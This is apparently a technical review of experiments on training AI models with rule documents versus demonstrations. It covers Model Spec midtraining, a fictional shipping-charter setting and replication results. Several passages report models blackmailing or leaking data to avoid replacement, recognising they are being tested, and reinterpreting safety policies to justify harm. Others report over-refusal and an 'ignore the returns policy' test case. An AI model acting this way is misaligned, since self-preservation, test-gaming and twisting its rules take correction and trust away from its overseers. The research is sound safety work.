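A model may also recognize a test that resembles its training data, and if it does, a perfect score is weak evidence of how it would act in a real emergency. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, researchers found internal features in that model that responded to the blackmail emails and seemed to represent how artificial they were. When the researchers suppressed these features, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Claude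 Haiku 4.5 is the other released model that trained on the temptations. According to its system card, quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic withheld full results on its expanded set of misconduct scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested.

In the advice data, unlike in the test, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks. But the data and the test overlap in subject. The researchers began generating the data by describing the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid conversation is about human oversight of automated systems, which a model also undermines when it blackmails someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers also tried many datasets and judged them on this test, so some of the advice data's lead may come from selection,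 and the separate assessment is better evidence of generalization.

For the refund policy, training conversations about opened appliances would be close to a test in which customers plead for refunds on them. Conversations in which a new employee asks how to handle a friend who wants a favour would be further away. An experimenter can describe each case by who has to decide, what product is involved, why the customer wants an exception and whether the assistant can issue the refund itself. The experimenter should check the rule documents in the same way, since a handbook may contain a worked case almost identical to a test question. The experimenter should then test both arms at several distances from the training data and leave the cases nearest to the tests out of both training sets.

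### Documents and stories

The document experiments trained base models on constitution documents and then on general chats, and compared them with a model trained without the documents. A large set of constitution documents, with many stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, more than 300 million tokens of documents and stories reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had to generalize beyond the situations in them.

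The baseline model wasn't trained on unrelated text in place of the documents, so it received less training as well as none of their content. A useful extra arm would train on stories about kind AIs written without access to the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might be enough. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but this doesn't show whether the constitution's principles or the characters' good behaviour caused the reduction.

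Many of these stories also come close to being demonstrations, since they show a character making a decision and narrate the reasons for it.

One experiment comes close to separating the effect of documents from that of demonstrations. It compared four starting models during later reinforcement learning, and the benefits of the documents lasted.

| | General chats | High-quality chats about harmlessness or values |
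|---|---|---|
| No constitution documents | One model | None |
| Constitution documents | One model | Two models |

The experiment has no model trained on the high-quality chats alone, which is the arm that a comparison of rule text with demonstrations most needs. That arm would show whether the documents added anything to good demonstrations, and whether those demonstrations could replace the documents. Without it, the experiment can still show that documents help a model trained on general chats, and that better chats help a model trained on documents.

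### How the result is retold

Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that teaching principles "can be more effective than training on demonstrations of aligned behavior alone", and that doing both seems to work best. The Next Web reported this as a finding that telling a model what to do works less well than showing it stories about characters who choose well and explain why, but Kutasov and colleagues' article includes no experiment comparing stories with plain instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites their work for the claim that teaching the values behind good behaviour, as well as examples, can help it carry over to new situations. That is a reasonable reading of the demonstration results, provided "teaching the values" includes writing them into the examples.

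The figures can't rank documents against demonstrations, even roughly, because the two experiments used different starting models and tests. In the demonstration experiment, 3 million tokens of advice cut average misalignment across three scenarios from 22% to about 1%, but the model was Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been through Anthropic's safety training. The document experiment started from a base model and ended with a blackmail rate of 19%.

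Evidence that explanations improve on bare rules is mixed as well. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions containing the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third used one rule, a commitment to American interests, to justify the other four. The choice of constitution made little difference on tests of misalignment and honesty. On the agentic misalignment test, the first two made the model somewhat worse than before training, and the third left it about the same. However, helping America's lead in AI is an odd reason to avoid harm, and a constitution with ordinary ethical reasons might do better.

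Zhang and colleagues compared a specification that explained the values behind its principles with one that gave more detailed rules instead. Training on responses written under either specification gave similar results, while training on responses written with only the principles' titles reduced misalignment less. Some of the benefit people attribute to giving reasons may therefore come from the extra detail about what to do. The specifications affected the trained model only through the responses, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained on the specifications themselves.

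## Model Spec midtraining: the same demonstrations after different rule texts

Li and colleagues' work on Model Spec midtraining includes an arm missing from Anthropic's document experiments, training on good demonstrations alone. In Model Spec midtraining, a model trains on synthetic documents about a specification of its intended behaviour and then on demonstrations of that behaviour. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they trained two models on different documents and then on identical demonstrations.

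### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

The smaller experiment used two specifications that contain the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributes them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. They then gave both models general instruction training and, after that, trained them on the same chats expressing the cheese preferences.

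In tests on other subjects, the affordability model consistently preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the America model agreed more with pro-American positions on economics and culture. These results are averages over four seeds.

The demonstrations were identical, so their number, format and quality cannot explain why the models differed. Extra training cannot explain it either, since both models were trained on documents. If the two document sets were alike in size and style, the difference must come from the documents' content or from chance.

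The same design could use the three refund conversations with two different handbooks. In one, the shop would take back sealed goods for 30 days because it can resell them, and in the other, it would take back only sealed kettles because only the kettle supplier accepts returns. Both explanations fit all three conversations, but the shop would refund the sealed toaster bought 25 days ago only under the first.

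The design shows that the text affects the final model, but not how. Documents praising American culture might make a model more pro-American even if it never sees a chat about cheese. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models that had the documents and the general instruction training but no cheese chats, and these models showed the intended values less strongly. So the cheese chats added to the effect, but they might have pushed any model slightly towards the same values, with or without the documents.

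### Four models and an interaction

Separating these possibilities takes four models: one with both kinds of training, one with each kind alone, and one with neither. If *T* is the score for the intended value, the interaction is

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{text}} - T_{\text{demo}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

The interaction is the amount by which the gain from both kinds of training together exceeds the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a model chooses the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with demonstrations alone and 60% with documents alone. If the gains simply added up, the model would choose it 65% of the time with both, so a result of 75% would mean an interaction of 10 percentage points.

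Li and colleagues' main experiment used company email scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test. In these scenarios, the model can avoid being replaced by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations with no tools. In one version, the answers included written reasoning, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

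| Misalignment rate | Qwen2.5-32B, no demonstrations | Qwen2.5-32B, demonstrations with reasoning | Qwen3-32B, no demonstrations | Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specification documents | 68% | 48% | 54% | 14% |
| Specification documents | *a* | 5% | *b* | 7% |

Li and colleagues plot the rates for documents alone (*a* for Qwen2.5 and *b* for Qwen3) but don't give the numbers. They report that neither stage alone came close to the effect of both together. On Qwen2.5, demonstrations alone lowered the rate by 20 points and both stages together lowered it by 63. The combined effect was therefore larger than the sum of the separate effects if documents alone lowered the rate by less than 43 points, leaving *a* above 25%. On Qwen3, demonstrations alone lowered the rate by 40 points and both stages together by 47, so the combined effect was larger than the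 sum only if *b* was above 47%.

The answer can also depend on the scale. Suppose documents alone reduced Qwen3's rate by 14 points, to 40%. The separate reductions would then add up to 54 points, 7 more than the combination achieved, so the interaction would be negative on an additive scale. But demonstrations alone cut the original rate to about a quarter, and a quarter of 40% is about 10%. The observed 7% is lower than that, so the combination would do better than expected on a proportional scale.

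For a developer who already has the demonstrations, the interaction matters less than how much adding documents improves on demonstrations alone. Adding documents lowered misalignment by 43 points on Qwen2.5 and by 7 on Qwen3. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning but no documents. This could help developers who want to monitor a model's written reasoning and therefore avoid training on it.

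The cheese and email experiments test two versions of the method, which differ in the order of training. The cheese experiment follows the usual order, with the documents before any chat training. For the email experiment, Li and colleagues trained models that had already learned to act as assistants. They explain in a reply to a reader of their LessWrong post that they wanted to know whether the method could reduce misalignment in production models.

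The two-by-two design also needs a control for the extra text. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, shows how much such a control can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, and it then boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects. When every training response also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. When the responses began instead with a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes, the rate was 62.5%, which is about 62% of the full gain. They have no explanation for this. Both sentences were part of the demonstrations, and it's unknown whether unrelated documents would have a similar effect.

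### The claim of 10 to 60 times less data

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. At every size, the models trained on the documents did better than those that were not. On Qwen2.5, they matched the other models with about 40 times fewer demonstrations. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These results come from a single seed.

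These savings don't include the document tokens. The largest demonstration set was 64 times the size of the smallest, so a 60-fold saving must come from comparing sets near the two ends of the range. The table gives the conversation length at which both routes would use the same total number of tokens, assuming that each saving starts from 1,250 conversations.

| Reported saving | Conversations with documents | Conversations without | Tokens per conversation for equal totals |
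|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1,250 | 75,000 | 556 |
| 40 times | 1,250 | 50,000 | 841 |
| 10 times | 1,250 | 12,500 | 3,644 |

With conversations of 1,000 tokens, the documents would save tokens in the first two cases but not in the third, where the route with documents would use about 42 million tokens and the route without them 12.5 million. If the 10-fold saving instead held between 8,000 and 80,000 conversations, the break-even conversation length would fall to 569 tokens. The claim is therefore mainly useful to a developer whose demonstrations are scarce or expensive to check.

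At high volume, the advantage on Qwen3 disappeared. Demonstrations with reasoning brought misalignment close to zero both alone and in the combination, so the test could not show which method was better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the documents might add little when developers use a lot of compute for reasoning training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers some support for this concern. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, aligned and misaligned documents led to about the same scores. That study used a different kind of document, so its results may not apply to explanations of a specification.

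### Reasons compared with more subrules

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules than Claude's constitution does. Explanations might help a model decide what to do when no rule applies, or they might be too vague to constrain it. Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications that shared the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the reasons behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. Training used the same number of document tokens and the same number of demonstration tokens for all three.

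Both additions lowered the overall misalignment rate. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety policies to justify a harmful action.

| Rate of policy misuse | Rules alone | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Because the lengths were matched, the advantage of reasons over subrules does not come from a longer specification. The comparison with rules alone is less reliable. That specification was shorter, so the same number of document tokens covered less material, probably with more repetition. The researchers also say that training on the bare rules introduced policy misuse, and a failure identified in one arm is likely to look worst there. This does not affect the gap between 12% and 2%, which is the best evidence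 here for explaining rules. On Qwen3, the gap was only 2 points.

Unlike in the cheese experiment, the demonstrations also differed between the three models, because each set followed a different specification. Reasons could have reduced policy misuse through the documents, the reasoning in the demonstrations, or both. Giving all three models the same demonstrations would measure how much the documents contributed. The overall result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' comparison of detailed rules with explained values.

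Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini 3 Flash is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The traits document that worked best in training explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. Earlier documents generated from a short list of traits tended to force a trait into conversations where it didn't belong. The team did not test these differences separately.

De la Fuente and Conmy varied the reasons in the demonstrations while keeping the recommendations the same. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice about food, pets and pest control. In one version, the answers justified the recommendations by concern for animals, and in another they gave ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the first version scored higher on expressed concern for animals when given new questions. But its training answers also expressed more concern, so a test of whether the model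 recommends different actions would be more informative.

### Repeating the work on other models

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment as closely as the released material allowed and extended it to six models. For each model, they trained versions with affordability documents, America documents or neither, then gave each version general chat training with or without the cheese demonstrations. This covers all four cells of the two-by-two design for both values. The table gives the interactions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals.

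| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

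Seven of the twelve intervals exclude zero, one of them only just, and the average interaction is about 6 points. Llama, the family in the original experiment, had a clear interaction only for the America documents, and Mistral Nemo only for the affordability documents. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects are small and inconsistent at this scale. They found stronger evidence that documents shift a model's values directly, regardless of the demonstrations.

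The interaction can also be positive when the demonstrations weaken the value. OLMo trained on the America documents was less pro-American after the cheese demonstrations than before them, yet its interaction was 0.092. This can happen if the demonstrations weaken the value in both models, but less in the one trained on the documents. For example, if the score falls from 40% to 25% without the documents and from 60% to 55% with them, the interaction is 10 points. A study should therefore report all four scores along with the interaction.

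The confidence intervals come from one seed per model. Variation between training runs affects an interaction more than a single score, because an interaction combines scores from four separately trained models. If each model's score had a standard deviation of 3 points across repeated runs, the interaction's standard deviation would be 6 points, as large as the average effect. Training each model with four seeds would reduce the interaction's standard error to 3 points.

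The results on agentic misalignment held up better. Baines and colleagues tested the released models again and got similar rates.

| Misalignment rate | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

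They also retrained some of the models themselves. Qwen2.5 reached 6% with documents and 44% without them, and Qwen3 reached 10.9% with documents. The benefit on Qwen2.5 therefore looks solid. On Qwen3, the documents' added benefit over demonstrations with reasoning was about 3 points in the repeated test, down from 7.

Baines and colleagues then replaced some of the demonstrations with answers that went against the specification, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to the same questions. Replacing 2%, or about 200 conversations, raised misalignment from 6% to 31% in the document-trained Qwen2.5 and from 44% to 65% in the model trained without documents. The document-trained model kept most of its advantage, but the contrary answers undid much of its training. At 20% contrary answers, its misalignment rate was 67%, the same as before any further training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to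 its original rate only when 80% of the answers were contrary.

Li and colleagues' version of this test suggested more resistance, but its curve for Qwen2.5 with documents started at about 50% misalignment before any contrary answers. Elsewhere they report 5% for the same condition, and the repeated runs agree with the lower figure. Starting at 50% leaves little room to rise towards the original 68%, so the curve makes the model look more resistant than it is.

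Training that lowers misalignment can also reduce other abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the Qwen3 models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that they were less accurate after training. They attribute this to the demonstrations, which Claude had written. Mixing in ordinary questions that Qwen3 had answered itself recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept misalignment low, so the loss of accuracy alone does not explain the low misalignment. Mixing in Claude's answers to the same questions did not help. Document-trained and demonstration-only models should therefore be trained with the same mixture of ordinary chats, written by the same model, and tested for general ability as well as misalignment.

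In the production setting of Gemini 3 Flash, demonstrations were more reliable than documents. Google DeepMind tested the trained models on tasks such as resisting a user's delusions over many turns and keeping to constraints under pressure to perform. Demonstrations improved results on every alignment test. Documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from demonstrations, but the team first spent many weeks getting no benefit from documents.

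## A fictional shipping charter: testing rules that were never demonstrated

A company with a long policy can usually demonstrate only some of its rules and has to hope that documents will teach the rest. The cheese and email experiments can't show how well this works, because neither separates the rules used in the demonstrations from the others. Baines and colleagues built a fictional setting, Dispatch, that does. A model acts as a clerk who assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a voyage. The documents covered all seven, but the demonstrations depended on only five.

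### One docket

Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least equals the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs this week, and it holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs this year. If crews tie, the clerk chooses the one with the most days since its last allocation, then the most deferrals this quarter, then the lowest registry rank. No two crews share a rank, so exactly one crew gets the run whenever any crew qualifies.

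One training example is a message from a night worker at a harbour office who needs a crew for a single run. The run takes three sailors five days, has a difficulty of 4 and requires a specialty in tide timing. All five crews have the specialty, and they have the same number of runs this year, deferrals and days since last allocation.

| Crew | Skill | Runs this week | Registry rank | Total quote in coins |
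|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 2 | 8 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 1 | 27 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 1 | 7 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 0 | 19 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 2 | 34 | 890 |

The message gives only the parts of each quote, so the model has to work out the totals. Kest charges a mobilization fee of 40, a daily rate of 20 for each of three sailors over five days, and a specialty supplement of 65, which add up to 405. Kest is both the cheapest crew and the only one with enough skill, so the charter and the cost rule select the same crew. The training response is just the run number and Kest's name, so the demonstration is ambiguous between the two rules.

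Changing one price turns it into a conflict case. With a mobilization fee of 400, Kest's quote would be 765, and a clerk minimizing cost would choose Uvara at 510. The charter never mentions money, so a clerk following it would still choose Kest, at 1.5 times the lowest price, which is about the average premium in the study's conflict cases. Uvara's low skill doesn't change the cost-minimizing choice, because skill is a condition of eligibility under the charter, which makes no strong claim that a less skilled crew couldn't do the job.

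### What the invented world controls

The fictional names and rules exclude most of a model's prior knowledge of shipping, but a model may still favor profit or fairness before it is trained on any of the documents. Baines and colleagues advise checking for such preferences in every new setting. In Dispatch, they corrected for them by adjusting prices until a control model, trained on unrelated text, chose the charter's crew and the cheapest crew about equally often. After ambiguous demonstrations, the Gemma 3 27B control chose the charter's crew in 43% of conflict cases and the cheapest in 47%. The Gemma 3 12B control still favored the cheapest crew, choosing it in 69% of cases and the charter's crew in 22%. If a control already chose the cheapest crew 95% of the time, documents about minimizing cost could barely increase that rate.

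They also advise checking that the competing rules are independent. The charter in their first version of Dispatch sometimes left several crews eligible, and models chose the cheapest. A model that followed this charter perfectly would therefore have looked partly motivated by cost. The researchers noticed the problem only when they tested a trained model, and now recommend writing easy test cases in advance, much as programmers write unit tests. They also suggest trying a new setting on a public chat model before paying for full midtraining.

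The refund policy has the same weakness as the first charter, because it doesn't specify whether slitting the outer carton counts as opening the item. A model that grants a refund after the carton has been slit may be misreading the rule, or it may grant refunds whenever the rule doesn't cover a case. An experimenter should either make the rule cover such cases or leave them out of the test.

Apart from the rule, the two sets of documents differ little. A planning model chose each document's title, audience and summary from a 52-word description of the background that mentioned neither rule. The same writing model produced two versions of each document, one for the charter and one for the cost rule. The researchers discarded documents that used crew or port names reserved for testing.

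One copy of each base model trained on charter documents, one on cost documents and one on unrelated text. All three copies then trained on general chats and 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations. The table shows how often each copy chose the charter's crew in conflict cases. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest base model, has about 110 billion parameters.

| Model | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Cost documents |
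|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90% | 37% | 5% |

When the demonstrations were identical, the documents largely determined which rule a model followed. The effect is much larger than in the repeated cheese experiments, and the comparison with unrelated text rules out extra training as the cause. However, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no effect from any amount of documents, and contrary answers in only 2% of the demonstrations reversed the preference of the larger charter-trained models.

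### Two clauses that no demonstration needed

The ambiguous demonstrations do not show which rule the model should follow. To test undemonstrated clauses, Baines and colleagues removed that ambiguity by using only demonstrations in which the answer was the charter's crew and that crew was not the cheapest. The two held-out clauses, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, never affected a training answer. They also don't affect the answer to the docket above, where every crew has completed fewer than three runs this week and has one deferral.

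A test of the weekly limit might have two crews with enough skill and the right specialty. Suppose Kest has completed three runs this week and six this year, while Ilyan has completed one this week and seven this year. The weekly limit excludes Kest, so the run goes to Ilyan. A model that had learned only the five demonstrated clauses would choose Kest, because Kest has made fewer runs this year.

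| Choices that follow the charter | GLM, unrelated text | GLM, charter documents | Gemma 27B, unrelated text | Gemma 27B, charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrated clauses | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Two held-out clauses | 19% | 53% | 26% | 37% |

Demonstrations alone were enough for the five clauses they covered, and documents added almost nothing. On the held-out clauses, documents added 34 points for GLM and 11 for Gemma. Even with the documents, GLM got nearly half of the held-out cases wrong, and Gemma got almost two-thirds wrong.

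The control models could have scored 19% and 26% without having learned the clauses. A model that skips the deferral comparison would go straight to registry rank, which sometimes selects the right crew by chance. If two crews are tied, this could happen half the time. The gain over the control is therefore a better measure of what a model learned from the documents than the raw score.

The experiment has no arm that demonstrates all seven clauses. Judging by the results on the five demonstrated clauses, a model trained that way would probably also score well above 90% on the weekly limit and deferrals. A more useful arm would take the model trained on unrelated text and add 10, 50 or 200 demonstrations of each held-out clause to its training. This would show how many demonstrations it takes to match the effect of the documents, which matters to a developer who finds a rule hard to demonstrate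 but could produce a few examples.

The demonstrations may have lowered the held-out scores. Each crew's entry in the printed docket includes its runs this week and its deferrals, but these figures never change the answer in thousands of demonstrations, so a model could learn to ignore them. An experimenter could test this by leaving both figures out of half the training dockets and comparing the results.

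Recalling the charter also seems to be part of the difficulty. In another test, naming the charter in the prompt made no significant difference to how often charter-trained Gemma 27B models followed it, but adding the full list of rules made them follow it more often.

### Worked cases inside the documents

The demonstrations left out two clauses, but the documents contained many examples of them. About half of the charter documents applied the rule to a specific case, and the others described the practice in general terms. The researchers kept the 12 topics balanced, so about 4,000 of the 47,633 documents would have worked through a case on one of the two held-out clauses, or about 2,000 per clause. If the 8,192 demonstrations were spread evenly over the other five clauses, each of those had about 1,600.

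One of these documents is a memo about four crews that tied on their first two comparisons. One crew, Pearltide, had four deferrals and a registry rank of 104, while another, Foxstar, had two deferrals and a rank of 12. An operator wrongly assigned Foxstar because of its lower rank, and a supervisor corrected the record to Pearltide. The same case would be a demonstration if a user's message gave the figures and the reply was "Pearltide".

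Baines and colleagues therefore replaced the worked documents on the two held-out clauses with the same number of tokens of general description, and kept the worked documents on the other five. They report that the benefit of the charter documents fell "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean the share of the gain that was lost or the share that was left.

| Model | Gain with worked cases | Gain left if the factor is the share lost | Gain left if the factor is the share kept |
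|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 34 points | 9 points | 25 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 points | 7 points | 4 points |

For GLM, the two readings lead to opposite conclusions about where most of the gain came from. If only 9 points of the gain were left, most of it came from the worked cases, but if 25 were left, most of it came from general description. Either way, description alone had some effect, and GLM followed the held-out clauses less than half the time (28% or 44%).

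The researchers conclude that a model needs demonstrations of a rule, in documents or in later training, to learn it robustly. But worked cases in documents don't seem to be enough, since GLM reached only 53% with them in the researchers' own results. Only the clauses in the chat demonstrations came close to 100%.

A separate experiment gives a clearer estimate of how much the worked cases contributed. The researchers removed them for every clause, trained Gemma 12B on the remaining descriptions, and then used the ambiguous demonstrations. The model chose the charter's crew in 37% of conflict cases, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases and 22% for the control. Descriptions alone therefore produced 15 of the 43 points gained over the control. However, this test measures which of two rules a model follows. On the held-out clauses, the researchers saw no major gain with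 or without worked cases.

Removing worked cases barely affected the model trained on cost documents, which chose the cheapest crew 79% of the time instead of 81%. Choosing the lowest total is a familiar skill, while the charter is a new procedure with an unusual order of comparisons. The earlier results on antonyms and "addiplication" followed the same pattern. The cost documents also had less room to raise the rate, because the control already chose the cheapest crew 69% of the time.

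Even the documents without worked cases contained some examples. The sample that Baines and colleagues print is a memo on deferrals. It describes two crews, Nettlewave and Pinewake, with the same number of runs this year and the same number of days since their last allocation. Nettlewave has three deferrals and Pinewake has one, and the next sentence gives precedence to the crew with more deferrals. The memo doesn't name the winner, but it is clearly Nettlewave. The instructions to the writing model allowed short illustrations like this and ruled out only cases that worked through a set of crews to a selection. Some of the gain attributed to description may therefore come from these small examples.

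The remaining worked documents may also have taught part of a held-out clause. A case decided by registry rank must first show that the crews are tied on deferrals, and the writing model was instructed to make every earlier comparison a tie. These documents show when a clerk should check deferrals, but not whether having more or fewer is better.

The researchers sorted documents by the label that specified which kind the writing model should produce. A stricter version would sort them by content, using the same check that counts the concrete decisions in each document. For the refund policy, this check would flag a handbook line such as "an opened blender, for instance, does not qualify", which contains a complete case. If removing every such line would make the handbook unnatural, the experimenter can keep them and report the number for each rule.

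### An invented version of Python

Baines and colleagues also tested held-out rules with documents about Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language. The demonstrations covered four of its rules: ending every line with two semicolons, passing results out of functions through an argument, declaring how much memory a variable needs, and counting list positions from 1. Four others appeared only in documents: writing logical operators in capitals, grouping the digits of large numbers, multiplying nested lists with the "@" sign, and using a negative index to leave out an item.

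Each test problem required one rule. The next table shows the share of answers that used that rule, both before demonstration training and after training on 256 or 1,024 examples. A tenth of the examples were ordinary chats.

| Model and rules | Before | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, demonstrated | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B, held out | 48% | 25% | 9% |
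| Gemma 4 31B, demonstrated | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B, held out | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, demonstrated | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, held out | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Control models without the Python 4 documents almost never used the held-out rules, so the documents had taught those rules. Training on demonstrations of the other four rules then undid much of that learning. The same models had used the held-out rules before the demonstrations, whereas in Dispatch a low held-out score could mean that the documents never taught the clause well.

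Use of the held-out rules didn't always decline. GLM's use of grouped digits fell from 57% to 48%, then rose to 62%. In a version with fewer documents, Gemma 31B's use of capitalized operators rose from 23% to 56%. Overall use of the held-out rules also rose in a reasoning version of Gemma 31B, from a very low starting rate to about 20% after demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

Part of the decline may have occurred because the researchers trained only on programs that contained none of the held-out patterns and ran without warnings. This excluded both "AND", which was a held-out pattern, and "and", which triggers a warning in Python 4. The model saw hundreds of programs that used neither operator, and it may have learned to avoid them. It may also have forgotten the documents. Training another copy for the same number of steps on ordinary chats alone would help distinguish these explanations,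 because forgetting could lower that copy's use of held-out rules too.

One appendix lists held-out problems among the training examples, but other parts of the paper state that the researchers never used them for training. The control models' results suggest that the problems were indeed left out. After 1,024 examples, these models used the held-out rules in 0% of answers, which would be very unlikely if the examples had shown those rules.

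A shop could have the same problem if its policy had an exception for gift receipts and the developer removed every conversation about gifts from the demonstrations. The model would then train on a thousand refund decisions that never involved the exception. The developer could find out whether the documents had failed to teach the exception or the demonstrations had weakened it by measuring how often the model applies it before, during and after demonstration training.

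### How far one run can be trusted

Most of these results come from one training run per condition, but the control models in Dispatch give a rough idea of how much the scores can vary. Four Gemma 27B controls were trained on different amounts of unrelated text and then on the same ambiguous demonstrations. They chose the charter's crew in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of conflict cases. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so random variation in the test cases accounts for only about one percentage point of error.

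The standard deviation of those four scores is about 8 points. If scores on the held-out clauses varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Gemma's gain from the charter documents was also 11 points, while GLM's gain of 34 points would be about three times that standard deviation. The held-out scores may be more stable because the demonstrations in that test were unambiguous, but checking this would require repeated runs.

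Baines and colleagues repeated the demonstration stage for some Gemma 12B models, starting each time from the same document-trained model, so the repeats measure only variation in the second stage. Li and colleagues used four seeds in their cheese experiment. Repeating both stages that many times would reduce the standard error of Gemma's gain to between 5 and 6 points.

Extra seeds would still test the same two clauses. The weekly limit is a simple threshold, whereas deferrals matter only after two ties, and a model could learn one much more easily than the other. Meinke and Evans avoided this problem by drawing their held-out items at random for each run. In Dispatch, each repetition could hold out a different pair of clauses, so the average would depend less on the choice of clauses.

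## Adversarial inputs and later training: how long the learned rule lasts

A model that applies a rule correctly in an ordinary test may still stop following it when a customer argues, or after the developer trains it on something else. A customer's argument leaves the weights unchanged, so it affects only that conversation, while later training changes the weights and can affect every conversation that follows. A model may keep following the rule in one case but not the other, so an experiment has to test them separately.

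### Writing the adversarial test

Someone who has read the training data can easily write a test that favours one arm. If the refund handbook discusses customers who claim to know the manager and the demonstrations never do, a test full of these claims will favour the handbook arm. The person writing the test should therefore see only the policy and the list of candidate rules, and finish before training starts. A second person can then compare the test cases with both training sets and remove near-copies.

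The table gives four kinds of case for the refund policy. In each one, the customer bought a blender 9 days ago.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary instruction | The customer tells the assistant to ignore the returns policy and refund an opened blender | Decline |
| Argument over several turns | The customer insists that looking inside a box isn't opening it, then threatens a bad review | Decline every time |
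| Disguised case | The customer describes the blender as "like new, tested once" and never mentions opening it | Decline |
| Harmless look-alike | The customer wants to return a sealed blender because a friend opened hers and disliked it | Refund |

The look-alikes show whether a model has simply become more likely to refuse. Suppose a test has 100 cases that the assistant should decline and 100 look-alikes that it should answer. One model declines 95 of the cases it should decline and 40 of the look-alikes, while another declines 85 and 5. The first model does better on the cases it should decline, but it makes only 155 correct decisions over the whole test, compared with 180 for the second.

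Baines and colleagues tested their GLM-4.5-Air models for over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The midtrained models refused somewhat more of the safe prompts than GLM without midtraining, and about as many of the unsafe ones.

The test should also include instructions that the assistant ought to follow. If the shop's own system prompt extends the refund period to 45 days over Christmas, the assistant should apply the new limit. The customer-service models trained on long policies were bad at this kind of update. A model like that could score well at resisting contrary instructions just because it ignores everything in the prompt that differs from its training.

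Each case needs a calm version so that the experimenter can separate the effect of pressure from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the rule-text model scores 80% on the calm versions and 60% under pressure, while the demonstration model scores 95% and 70%. The demonstration model makes more correct decisions under pressure, but it loses 25 points, compared with 20 for the rule-text model. Both models keep about three-quarters of their calm scores. Reporting all four scores lets readers make whichever comparison they need.

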